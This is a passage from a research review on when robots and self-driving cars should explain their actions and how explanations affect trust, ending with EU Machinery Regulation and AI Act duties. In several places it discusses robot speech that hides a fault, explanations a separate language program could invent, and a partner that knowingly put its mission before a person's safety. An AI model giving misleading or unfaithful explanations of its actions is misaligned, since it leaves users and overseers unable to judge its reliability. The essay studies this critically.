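| The key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

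People found an explanation least useful when it only named the robot's action, as in "I am going to the dishwasher." Extra detail made a good explanation slightly worse, but even a long list of beliefs did far better than naming the action, probably because the list included the relevant fact.

Wang and colleagues turned these results into a rule for when to speak. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of the actions that the user expects to come next. Before it moves from action a to action b, it checks whether b is in that set:

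if b is not in N(a), explain b and add b to N(a)

Suppose that after "receive the order to load the cups", the set contains only "go to the table". If the robot is about to go to the dishwasher instead, it explains itself and adds "go to the dishwasher" to the set. The next time it gets the same order, it goes to the dishwasher without explaining itself.

If all the sets start empty, the robot explains every transition between actions the first time. A job with 20 different actions has 19 transitions, so its first run could involve 19 explanations. Designers can avoid this by adding obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, because the person who gave the order knows why it is driving into the kitchen and a housemate may not.

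A second procedure determines what the robot says. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans above it, then searches ahead for the first action that will change one of those conditions. In the dishwasher example, the condition is that the door is closed and the action is opening it, so the robot can say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it." The robot leaves out everything it plans to do afterwards.

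The rule takes little computation and is easy to check, but it has the robot explain an action only once, even if circumstances change. Once the robot has explained why it goes to the dishwasher first, it will do so silently even on an evening when the door is already open, when its owner would have most reason to be puzzled. The rule would also never make a robot speak when it stops and does nothing, because there is no next action to check. Yet Han and Yanco found that people who saw such a robot wanted to know about its earlier behaviour.

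Wang and colleagues built the rule into a simulated household robot but didn't test it on users. Storing the relevant circumstances with each pair of actions would be a simple improvement, because "go to the dishwasher when it is closed" and "go to the dishwasher when it is open" would then count as different steps.

### When checking feels like work

Robots also talk to check that they have understood, and the person then has to answer as well as listen. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a burden this is. The 32 participants, mostly students, each worked across a table from Tiago, a mobile robot that used its arm to fetch things they couldn't reach.

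Each participant did two tasks. In one, they stocked a grocery shelf with 3D-printed food. In the other, they prepared an injection for an imaginary critically ill patient while a timer counted down from ten minutes. A second robot, a talking head called Diego, also gave Tiago scripted requests phrased as hints, so every participant saw how Tiago handled indirect requests, whatever they said to it themselves.

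The researchers divided the participants into four groups of eight. Depending on the group, Tiago either asked before acting, for instance whether the person wanted a test tube placed in the middle of the table, or acted without asking. It also either understood requests correctly or misread them in a plausible way, such as by taking "Can you…?" as a question about its abilities. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much effort they had put into communicating, and at the end the researchers interviewed them for about 20 minutes.

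The version of Tiago that didn't ask questions still made natural remarks as it started to move. It also repeated the person's own words for objects, while the version that asked used more precise descriptions. The study therefore compares two styles of talking, and the questions may not account for all of the difference between them.

Participants found communication easiest when Tiago understood them and simply acted. Communication felt like more work when the robot asked first, even though it had understood them. In the researchers' statistical model, asking multiplied the odds of a higher effort rating by 3.3 in the grocery job and by about 2.6 in the medical one.

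Those two numbers deserve little weight. There are only 64 effort ratings, yet the standard error for the effect of asking is 0.002, hundreds of times smaller than the standard errors for some other effects in the same analysis. A standard error that small is a common sign that the software failed to fit the model properly, so the very low p-value is not reliable either.

The interviews are more convincing. One participant whose robot understood everything "just wanted to press a skip button" at times, and wished to hear questions only when a misunderstanding was likely. Another began wording requests very precisely so that Tiago wouldn't ask about them, though Tiago had been right every time. People grew impatient even when they were only watching Tiago check Diego's requests. The robot did more of the talking, but this didn't save them any effort.

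People felt differently about the medical job. Several welcomed the questions or wanted more of them, and one whose robot misread requests but asked questions praised it as "very careful". Some also found it helpful to hear their vague request restated clearly. One person, whose Tiago misread requests and acted without asking, first asked whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was, so that they could correct it before it picked up the wrong box. But six participants said the higher stakes didn't affect their feelings because they knew it was a simulation, so a nurse with a real patient might want even more checking.

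Zhang and colleagues recommend that a robot ask when the stakes are high, especially if it is unsure. For a low-stakes request, they think it can act on its best guess as long as the person can interrupt. This is sensible advice if the robot is usually right, but one that keeps guessing wrong without asking will soon annoy people. A participant whose Tiago robot behaved this way said, "I don't want Tiago to be my colleague."

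### Is it worth speaking?

These findings suggest a simple calculation. A robot should speak if

p × C > L

Here p is the chance of a misunderstanding if the robot stays silent, C is how bad the misunderstanding would be, and L is the burden of listening. The robot may have misunderstood the request, or the person may misread what the robot is doing and get in its way.

Pepper's self-talk added 24 seconds to the napkin request, so L is 24 seconds in this case. Suppose that the user would lose 120 seconds to a mistake, because they have to notice it, give the order again and wait. Speaking then saves time on average only if p × 120 is more than 24, so p, the chance of a mistake, has to be above 20 per cent.

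Over many requests, talking every time can take more time than it saves. If a robot misunderstands 5 requests in 100, staying silent loses 5 × 120 = 600 seconds, while thinking aloud on every request takes 100 × 24 = 2,400. The best robot would talk only when it was in doubt. If it could pick out 10 doubtful requests that included 4 of the 5 misunderstandings, it would talk for 240 seconds and lose 120 to the mistake it missed, a total of 360 seconds.

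Shorter remarks change the answer even more. The values in the table below are rough guesses, except for Pepper's 24 seconds, which was measured.

| What the robot says | Cost of listening | Cost of a mistake | Speaking pays if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper's self-talk about the napkin | 24 seconds | 2 minutes | 20% |
| One short question about the napkin, with the answer | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | 3.3% |
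| "Turning off the light" | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 40% |
| "Alarm set for 9 AM" | 2 seconds | 1 hour | 0.06% |

The last two rows show why people may want a spoken confirmation for an alarm but not for a light. They can see and correct a wrong light within seconds, but without a confirmation they won't find out that an alarm is set for the wrong time until they have overslept. Google's shortened reply still includes the time, which is the detail most worth checking.

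The formula assumes that speaking always prevents the mistake. If people catch only half of the mistakes because they have stopped listening, the benefit halves and Pepper's threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Talking too much therefore makes a robot's warnings less effective. How much of a nuisance a two-second remark is also depends on what the person is doing, and it is worse for someone on the telephone.

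Lost time is a poor measure of some mistakes. People wouldn't risk an injury to save a few seconds, so a robot that handles knives or medicines has to weigh possible harm separately from delay and speak before acting even when the chance of injury is tiny. If an action is easy to undo, the robot can start moving while it talks. The talking still takes some of the person's attention, but they don't have to wait.

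p is the hardest number to obtain, because a robot that has misunderstood a request may be confident that it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that how people talk offers a clue. Someone who hints at what they want probably thinks the robot understands, or that the job doesn't matter much. If they switch to blunt, exact orders, they may have decided that it doesn't understand, and the robot should start checking. The clue is imperfect, since participants also gave more direct orders in the medical job because more was at stake.

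### Chimes, lights and movement

A robot can reduce the time users spend listening by replacing words with a short sound. Alexa's brief chime signals that the assistant is responding, but it sounds the same whether the right lamp or the wrong one has come on. "Okay" has the same weakness, so a user who can see the lamps loses almost nothing when a chime replaces it. When a user sets an alarm, though, a chime would leave out the detail they need to check, which is the time it is set for.

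Lights are quieter still, and people can ignore them while talking to someone else. But people can also misread lights. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which users thought a robot's status lights showed whether it had detected their gestures, when the lights only showed whether it was moving or standing still. One spoken sentence could have prevented this misunderstanding. A light works best when it has a single meaning and somebody has explained it once.

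The robot has to move anyway, so showing its intention through movement adds no burden for the listener. If it heads straight for the lamp its owner meant, it doesn't need to say anything, and if it heads for the wrong one, the owner can stop it. One participant who worked with the Tiago robot that made mistakes and didn't ask questions pointed out that they could at least correct it once it had started. This only works if the robot moves slowly enough and the person is watching.

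Movement conveys reasons less well. When the robot in Han and Yanco's videos kept moving its arm towards the cup, the movement gave viewers more to ask about, and they still wanted to know what the robot was trying to do.

### Questions nobody asks

A robot could also stay silent until someone asks for a reason. Some researchers have built interfaces with a "Why did you do that?" button, which Stange and Kopp call a straightforward way to detect that a user needs an explanation.

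People ask robots for explanations less often than designers expect. Stange and Kopp report that participants in their interaction study were reluctant to request explanations even though the researchers had told them to. Most people in the pilot tests for the Minecraft rescue task never asked the robot for information either. These people may have had questions but felt awkward asking a robot, or been unsure what it could answer.

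A robot also needs a record of its actions to answer questions about them later. The first version of Stange and Kopp's robot could explain only what it was doing at that moment, but the study showed that people also needed to ask about earlier behaviour. The researchers later gave it a searchable memory of past events, so that a user could ask, for example, why it had driven away earlier.

A more serious objection is that users can't ask about something they failed to notice. In *When to explain*, Krause and Vossen (2020) argue that a robot that explains itself only when asked will miss many occasions to do so. It may have observed something the user overlooked, which Krause and Vossen consider especially relevant in homes for elderly people. They propose that a robot should also explain itself when it is uncertain, when its beliefs conflict with the user's, or when the two disagree about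 how to reach a goal.

They also suggest that a robot could look for signs of confusion, such as lowered eyebrows, head scratching, or an "um", which tends to mark more uncertainty than an "uh". *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking* tested one such signal in a virtual cooking task. People's eyes moved differently when they were confused, when the software agent made an error and when the work was going well. A program could predict confusion or an error from these patterns, and did best with 3 to 5 seconds of eye-tracking data. That is quick enough to offer an explanation before the person gives up, but often too slow to prevent a mistake. A household robot would also need to track its owner's eyes, which some people would not want.

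Detecting confusion doesn't solve the problem of unnoticed events, because people aren't confused by events they haven't noticed. Suppose a robot sets out three kinds of tablet for its owner every evening, and one kind has run out. It sets out the other two and closes the box. The owner, who never counts the tablets, has no question to ask and shows no sign of confusion.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the robot would speak on the first evening, because it closed the box after the second kind of tablet and not the third. But it would then add this step to the set of expected steps and say nothing the next evening, when the tablets were still missing. Missing a dose is much worse than having to listen to "There are no more blood pressure tablets," so the robot should say this every evening until somebody buys more.

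## Do spoken reasons lead people to trust a robot too much?

A robot that gives its owner a sensible reason every evening may persuade them to stop checking the tablets. This saves the owner some effort if the robot never makes a mistake, but if it sometimes misses a tablet, they were safer when they trusted it less. An experiment showing that explanations raise trust therefore doesn't show that they benefit the owner.

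The aim is calibrated trust. To measure it, researchers have to vary the robot's reliability as well as its speech, and then compare

gap = trust in the reliable robot − trust in the faulty robot

Suppose people rate their trust in a silent robot at 80 out of 100 when it works properly and 40 when it is faulty, and their trust in a talking version at 90 and 85. Speech has raised average trust from 60 to 87.5, but it has also shrunk the gap between the working and faulty robots from 40 points to 5, so people trust the faulty robot almost as much as the working one. A useful explanation would widen that gap, as the scouting robot's confidence figures did when they helped people overrule it when its camera was faulty. Most of the experiments below tested only one level of reliability, so they can't measure the gap.

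Research on other kinds of AI gives some reason to expect that spoken reasons can lead people to trust a robot too much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review of the field, cites a study in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" rather than judging each one by its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The review also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. Robot users have the advantage that they can often see whether the robot has done the job.

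### Watching a robot open medicine bottles

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, used 64 human demonstrations to teach a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot chose each action by combining two models: a planner that had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and a touch model that used the forces on the gripper.

The researchers divided 150 people into five groups and showed everyone videos of the robot opening a bottle once and failing once. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw a live display of the planner's steps, the forces, or both. The fifth group read a short summary of the key actions at the end, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation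 and predicted the robot's next action from a list of eight.

People who saw the planner's steps, with or without the forces, trusted the robot significantly more than those who saw no explanation or read the summary. Neither the forces alone nor the summary raised trust significantly. The summary and the displays that included the planner's steps all helped people predict the robot's actions, and the paper reports no significant difference in predictions between the summary and those displays.

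All five groups had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, so the extra trust came from the display. The study can't show whether the robot deserved that trust. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that watching the steps makes people feel the robot is making rational decisions, but a robot that nearly always fails could give just as strong an impression.

The display of the touch model did least for trust, but on the bottle that the robot had to pinch in the right places, the touch model alone did better than the planner alone. The paper advises roboticists to combine components that gain trust with components that perform well. But a display chosen to win trust may reassure people about a component that isn't doing the hardest part of the job.

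This result provides little evidence about speech, because the live displays were diagrams. The summary also differed from them in timing, detail and format. The evidence on trust is weaker than it looks, because none of the differences would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Five groups make ten possible pairs, so a p-value would have to be below 0.005, and the lowest for trust was 0.019. The two best displays' advantage in prediction over no explanation would remain significant, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004.

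### Speech that hides a fault

Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, varied how well the robot behaved. They showed online participants a video in which someone presented an object to Epi, a humanoid robot. Epi turned its head either towards the object or in a random direction. In the first experiment, with 110 people, it then recited facts about the object. In the second, with 117 people, it stayed silent.

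| | Perceived intelligence, looked at the object | Perceived intelligence, looked elsewhere | Did the fault lower trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epi spoke | 4.14 | 3.93 | No significant difference (p = 0.179) |
| Epi was silent | 3.31 | 3.04 | Yes (p < 0.05) |

The faulty robot that spoke seemed more intelligent than the faultless robot that didn't. Krantz and colleagues think this is why speech almost completely prevented the loss of trust.

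Calling this repair would be generous, because Epi never mentioned where it had looked and recited the same facts whether or not it had looked at the object. Viewers who heard it knew no more about the fault than viewers of the silent robot, and the fault remained. If Epi's job depended on looking in the right direction, its speech would have obscured a reason to distrust it.

The first group may have had a good reason to overlook the fault, though. The researchers told them that Epi was being developed to answer children's questions in a classroom. Epi gave facts about the right object even after looking away from it, so the fault apparently didn't stop it from doing that job. The researchers told the second group, in the silent experiment, that Epi was reporting the objects it saw to an operator. Looking the wrong way would interfere with that job, so the same head movement was a more serious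 fault.

The first group also believed that the study was about voices, which may have drawn their attention away from the robot's gaze, and they were 12 years younger on average. The researchers also did not test directly whether speech changed the effect of the fault, and one result can be significant and another not even if the two effects are nearly the same size. An experiment that varied both speech and gaze, and told all participants the same thing about its purpose, would settle much of this uncertainty.

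A robot's talk probably does less to hide a fault when the fault spoils the user's own task. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), 59 young adults with engineering backgrounds used a mobile robot or a robot arm. The polite version greeted them, offered choices and avoided imposing on them, while the strict version did none of this. Each version either worked correctly or made deliberate mistakes. With both robots, participants rated the strict version that worked above the polite version that made mistakes. Correctness therefore mattered more than manners, though people might still have trusted a faulty robot more if it was polite than if it was strict.

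People also react very differently to the same kind of mistake. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 80 people searched for a cube with a robot whose competence and attentiveness varied. One participant said, "Once it got it wrong, I lost all confidence in it." Another thought the robot was probably right because "it is very technological".

A robot that explains its failure gives people some basis for trusting it. *Trust violations due to error or choice* tested this with a virtual human or robot partner that led participants through dangerous surroundings and was supposed to warn them. After participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite knowing the risk. The first explanation restored trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored trust only in its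 ability. It made no difference whether the partner was human or robotic.

The reaction to the second explanation makes sense. The partner's sensors were working, but it had put the mission before the participant's safety and might do so again. The reaction to the first explanation is harder to defend, because a robot that has missed one threat may miss the next, and admitting the mistake doesn't improve its sensors. An honest explanation can therefore restore trust without the robot becoming any more reliable. It would be more useful for the robot to say when it is likely to fail again, for example, "I can't detect wires in the dark."

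### Explanations and experience

If an explanation leads people to overrate a robot, they may correct their opinion after watching it work. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked people to supervise an unfamiliar robot while doing their own task. Some of them first received an explanation of how the robot would behave. The researchers measured trust by how willing people were to do their own task and leave the robot to itself.

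In the first trials, people who had received the explanation concentrated more on their own task than those who had not, at the risk of neglecting the robot. After several trials, the difference had disappeared and both groups trusted the robot equally. The participants' survey answers did not reveal these changes. This is a problem for most research on trust and explanations, including the inner-speech experiments with Pepper, because that research relies on questionnaires.

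People seem to have relied on the explanation until they had their own experience with the robot. This limits how long a misleading explanation can do harm, but the first few runs are also when nobody knows how well the robot works in a new place. People who have heard a reassuring explanation will be watching the robot least closely during those runs.

People also learn little about rare failures from experience. If a robot fails once in every 200 runs, the chance that somebody sees no failure in their first ten is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 per cent. Nearly everyone would conclude that the robot is safe to leave alone, whether or not it had explained itself.

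### A robot that is "upset"

News reports of the lunch-table experiment quoted Pepper as saying that the request to put the napkin on the fork "upsets" it. Pepper was reciting a sentence its designers had written, and the published design includes no measure of distress. "This breaks the etiquette" would have given the user the same reason without suggesting that the robot had feelings.

People rarely expect a robot to explain itself in terms of feelings. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one household robot. Groups of 60 saw Toyota's HSR, which looks like a machine with an arm; the small humanoid Nao; or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each person read about ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from that robot.

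| Robot | Human-likeness, out of 100 | Explanations that implied a human-like mind |
|---|---|---|
| HSR | 10 | 64% |
| Nao | 46 | 72% |
| Nadine | 97 | 74% |

The more human the robot looked, the more often people expected it to explain itself as a person would, but the correlation was weak (0.176). Appearance mattered less than one might infer from the high percentages, since even the machine-like HSR reached 64 per cent. The researchers used a broad definition and counted "The fridge was empty" as implying a human-like mind, because the robot must have perceived the fridge. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling, such as the robot being "fed up of being inside".

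Pepper's remark was therefore unusual as well as unfounded. The study didn't measure which explanations people would prefer or trust, so it can't show whether such a remark does harm. Kopecka and Such suggest that a robot could use less human-like explanations when people are likely to overestimate its abilities. For example, "My camera did not detect a cup" gives a better idea of what might go wrong than "I didn't see a cup."

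An explanation can also change what people think of a robot's character. In an experiment in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), the robot's explainability affected both people's moral trust in it and their trust in its performance, while its predictability affected only their trust in its performance. A robot can explain well why it chose a corridor without being any more honest or fair, so moral trust gained this way would have little to support it.

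*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on human-like behaviour and mistakes in which people made decisions face to face with Pepper. The experiment combined brain scans, hormone tests, questionnaires and observation. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men took part for about two and a half hours each, while a hidden operator controlled the robot. Pepper said the same things to all of them, but it made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half and stayed still with the rest.

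In one task, the participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In another, he ranked five paintings and could change the ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. Pepper gave sound reasons in the first two rounds. In the third, it defended its choices with illogical reasons, made irrelevant remarks, interrupted, and asked the participant to repeat himself.

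*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot Pepper's influence on people's choices fell by more than half once it began making errors. People's reported trust also fell sharply, and both drops occurred whether or not the robot was expressive. Reasons evidently don't persuade people just because a robot gives them, although the study can't separate the effect of the illogical reasons from that of the interruptions.

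With the expressive robot, errors also produced more activity in brain areas that people use to think about other minds. Participants with more oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the erring robot less. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make a robot's errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". Their evidence is mainly correlations between the brain, hormone and trust measures, and follow-up analyses that varied the order of the rounds gave only weak support for the hormone result. In the main experiment the errors always came last, so tiredness may also have affected the results.

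Speech appeared to protect people's trust in Epi when it had a fault, but not their trust in Pepper. This is probably because Epi's fault was in its gaze, which a listener can ignore, whereas Pepper's faults were in the conversation itself.

### What a car should say, and when

A driver who trusts a semi-autonomous car too much may stop watching the road. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), the driving study mentioned earlier, tested 64 students in a simulator whose car braked by itself for obstacles and pedestrians. About a second before the car braked, a voice told one group "Car is braking", another "Obstacle ahead", and a third "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

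Drivers accepted the system more when its messages gave the reason. They scored it 24.3 on average, against 21.4 without the reason, on an index of words such as "reliable" and "intelligent". Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" went over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. But drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", drove no more safely than those who heard no message, even though they thought better of the car.

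Drivers drove most safely with the full message, but they disliked it. Koo and colleagues think it gave them too much to take in. A carmaker that chose its messages by customer ratings would reject the message linked to the safest driving. The safety result is tentative, because only one of the six safety measures, road-edge incidents, showed a significant effect.

The timing of a message matters as well as its content. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated, fully self-driving car. On one ride the car gave no explanations. On another it explained each unexpected action 7 seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third it explained within a second of acting, and on a fourth it asked for permission first.

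People trusted the car significantly more when it explained in advance than on any of the other three rides. Explaining after the event didn't increase trust, and the two rides with explanations together did not produce significantly more trust than the silent ride (p = 0.482). The explanations had no significant effect on anxiety or mental workload. The car seemed less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained in advance, perhaps because it appeared unable to decide for itself.

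Du and colleagues argue that timing explains why earlier studies disagreed. In those studies, drivers trusted a car more if it spoke before acting. Explaining only after asking the driver to take over didn't increase trust, although drivers felt they understood the car better. The argument is plausible, but their experiment didn't include a car that gave advance warning without a reason, such as "Slowing down", which might have worked just as well. Each ride also had different events, such as a police car on one and a lorry on another, which may account for some of the difference.

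Newer studies generally find that the content and timing of an explanation both matter. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak, reviews this work and reports that giving reasons can improve understanding and trust more than describing the action. Reactions also depend on the risk and difficulty of the situation, culture, and whether the explanation is correct. In Koo's and Du's experiments, the cars always acted sensibly and their explanations were true, so neither experiment shows how the same voice would affect trust in a car that didn't deserve it.

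### Wrong explanations of correct driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) varied the accuracy of a self-driving car's explanations while keeping its driving the same. Their 232 participants, mostly young people in the United States, watched short simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions that differed only in the explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one version explained this correctly and another said "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." The worst version said "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road", although the car was not merging.

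| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of answers in which people would rather rely on the car than take control fell from 36.5 to 24.3 and then to 16 per cent. Confidence in the driving also fell, although the driving was identical, and the wrong reason alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of that fall. Confidence fell further when the wrong announcement described something that would have caused a crash if the car had done it.

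Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that explanation errors lowered people's opinion of the driving, but people aren't necessarily wrong to react this way. If the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may wrongly predict where the pedestrian will go next, so passengers are right to worry even though it stopped in time on this occasion. If the driving system recognised the pedestrian and a separate language program made the error, the drop in trust is undeserved. Passengers can't tell which has happened, because they can't tell whether the explanation is faithful.

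Everyone saw the same drive with correct and incorrect explanations, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on an ordinary journey. The study also didn't test a car that gave no explanations, so it can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none. It does show that people who can check an explanation against the road don't simply accept it.

### Can an explanation lower misplaced trust?

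Defenders of talking robots can reply that explanations also give people reason to trust a robot less, because they expose its mistaken beliefs. If a car mistakes pedestrians for cyclists and says nothing, people can't notice the error until it affects the car's driving.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 39 passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each took three rides of four or five minutes. On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal any errors, with both bicycles and vans called "vehicles" and a red light called a "traffic sign". On the other two, the explanations were specific, but some contained a mistake about what the car had detected. The error rate was 1 in 22 on one of these rides and half on the other. The car drove safely every time.

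| Average, from 1 to 7 | Vague explanations | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors than on either of the other rides. One passenger wrote that the car had not correctly understood its surroundings, "which made me trust its judgement less". Passengers gave almost the same safety and anxiety ratings when the explanations were vague as when they were specific and revealed few errors. A manufacturer could therefore reassure passengers about a car with poor perception just by having it speak vaguely.

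Perceived safety on the vague ride did not differ significantly from that on either of the other rides, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that passengers felt less safe with vague explanations that hid errors. The experiment also doesn't prove that the passengers' anxiety was justified, because Omeiza and colleagues designed the errors so that they never affected the driving. It shows that explanations can lower trust, but not that they lower it for cars that deserve less trust.

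The evidence for that is weaker, and the best of it comes from the scouting experiment. The test driver also rightly became more cautious after seeing CW-Net's low "Close to cyclist" reading, but that was one professional driver on a private track. In both cases, people saw a number or a sensor reading that conflicted with what the machine was telling them or doing, rather than hearing a robot give fluent reasons for its actions.

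*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users check a system's advice themselves, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong before they accept it. This could suit a robot about to hand out medicine, because a few seconds' delay would do little harm. It would be dangerous in a car that has to brake, and tiresome for routine tasks such as moving a cup.

Passengers also have to be watching the road to notice that an explanation is wrong. The people in the driving experiments were watching, so they could see that the "cyclist" was on foot. A passenger who is reading when the car announces a cyclist has no reason to doubt it, and the car's sensible tone may encourage them to keep reading.

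## What do law and standards require a robot to explain?

From 20 January 2027, some robots sold in the European Union will have to tell their operators what they are about to do and why. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, imposes this duty as part of its safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. According to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, these requirements apply to manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain, such as importers. A care home that only uses a robot therefore doesn't owe anybody an explanation under this law.

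Section 1.1.6(g) of the regulation's Annex III covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to tell operators, in terms they can understand, about its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why". A warehouse robot could do this by saying, "I'm going round by the loading bay because aisle 4 is blocked."

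### What the duty leaves out

The clause appears in section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, as the last of seven principles that manufacturers must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Others include giving people enough room to move and not making them work at the machine's pace. This is an odd place for a rule about giving reasons, because a revealing explanation can be stressful. In a study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers were more anxious when specific explanations exposed many perception errors than when vague ones hid them. A manufacturer who cared only about reducing stress could therefore choose vague explanations.

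The clause protects only operators, whom the regulation defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A colleague who walks through the warehouse is at most an "exposed person", someone inside a danger zone. If the operator can't check that the zone is empty, and nothing prevents the machine from starting while someone is there, the machine must warn exposed persons with a sound or light signal and give them time to leave, but it doesn't have to give a reason.

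The robot doesn't have to speak either. The regulation mentions words and gestures as ways of responding to people, but it doesn't specify how a robot should communicate its plans, so a screen might be enough. Because the phrase "such as" comes before "why", giving reasons is arguably only an example, not a requirement. The clause also covers only planned actions, so a robot could comply without being able to answer "Why did you do that?"

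The clause's biggest omission is faithfulness, since it doesn't require the stated reason to be the one that produced the action. The operator would understand the sentence about the blocked aisle even if a separate language program had invented the blockage.

Many of the robots in the experiments described above would fall outside the clause. Pepper followed rules its designers had fixed in advance, so its behaviour was hardly "self-evolving". It is less clear whether the term covers a neural network that learns in the factory and stops learning before sale. The regulation also excludes motor vehicles, machines built for temporary laboratory research, and many household appliances that other EU safety laws cover. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home is probably exempt, while one built for hospitals may not be. A general-purpose kitchen robot could be hard to classify.

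### A record for the authorities

Section 1.2.1 of the same annex requires the same kinds of machine to record data on how their safety software makes decisions. The data must remain available for a year after collection, but only so that the manufacturer can show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the annex's requirements. A separate log of changes to the machine and its safety software must cover five years.

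If the warehouse robot hit a worker, the record might show that the safety software had mistaken the worker for a shelf just before the collision. An investigator couldn't learn that from the robot's remark about aisle 4, which was only meant to help the operator.

The section doesn't give the injured worker a right to see the record, and the record covers only safety decisions. During the track test with a cyclist, Motional's car stopped because a separate emergency system braked, while the car's planner ignored the cyclist. The regulation doesn't apply to cars, but a warehouse robot could have the same design. A record limited to the robot's emergency system would show a correct stop and could miss the fault in the planner.

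Neither section has changed since 2023. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes only one amendment, on goods needed in a crisis, and a second amendment in July 2026 left both sections as they were.

### What the AI Act adds

Three duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 come close to requiring explanation. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which the act identifies by their use or by the product they are part of.

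- Under Article 13, the maker must give deployers, the organisations that use the system, enough information to interpret its output and use it properly.
- Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system. They need to understand its limits, be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to stop it.
- Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision that was based on certain high-risk systems and seriously affects them.

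None of these articles requires a robot to explain its own movements. Good instructions, a clear display and a stop button could satisfy Articles 13 and 14, and under Article 86 the deployer provides the explanation.

These duties will also apply to fewer robots than originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, and most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards at work, describes this change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French organisation EUROGIP, says that manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

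The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, as well as its rules on keeping logs. Their wording will determine whether robot makers have any duties on explanations beyond those in section 1.1.6(g).

The act will still apply directly to some robots. It covers high-risk AI in medical devices, with the main duties starting on 2 August 2028, and systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that evaluate workers, with duties starting on 2 December 2027. If a warehouse's robots also scored its staff, a worker dismissed because of those scores could use Article 86 to ask the employer to explain the part the scores played, but not to find out why a robot had taken a detour past the loading bay.

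The program that writes a robot's explanations may fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the July 2026 regulation, AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't perform a safety function, and a language program that only talks to the operator seems to fit that description. It could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, as when a robot announces a left turn and then turns right into someone.

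### Rules outside the EU

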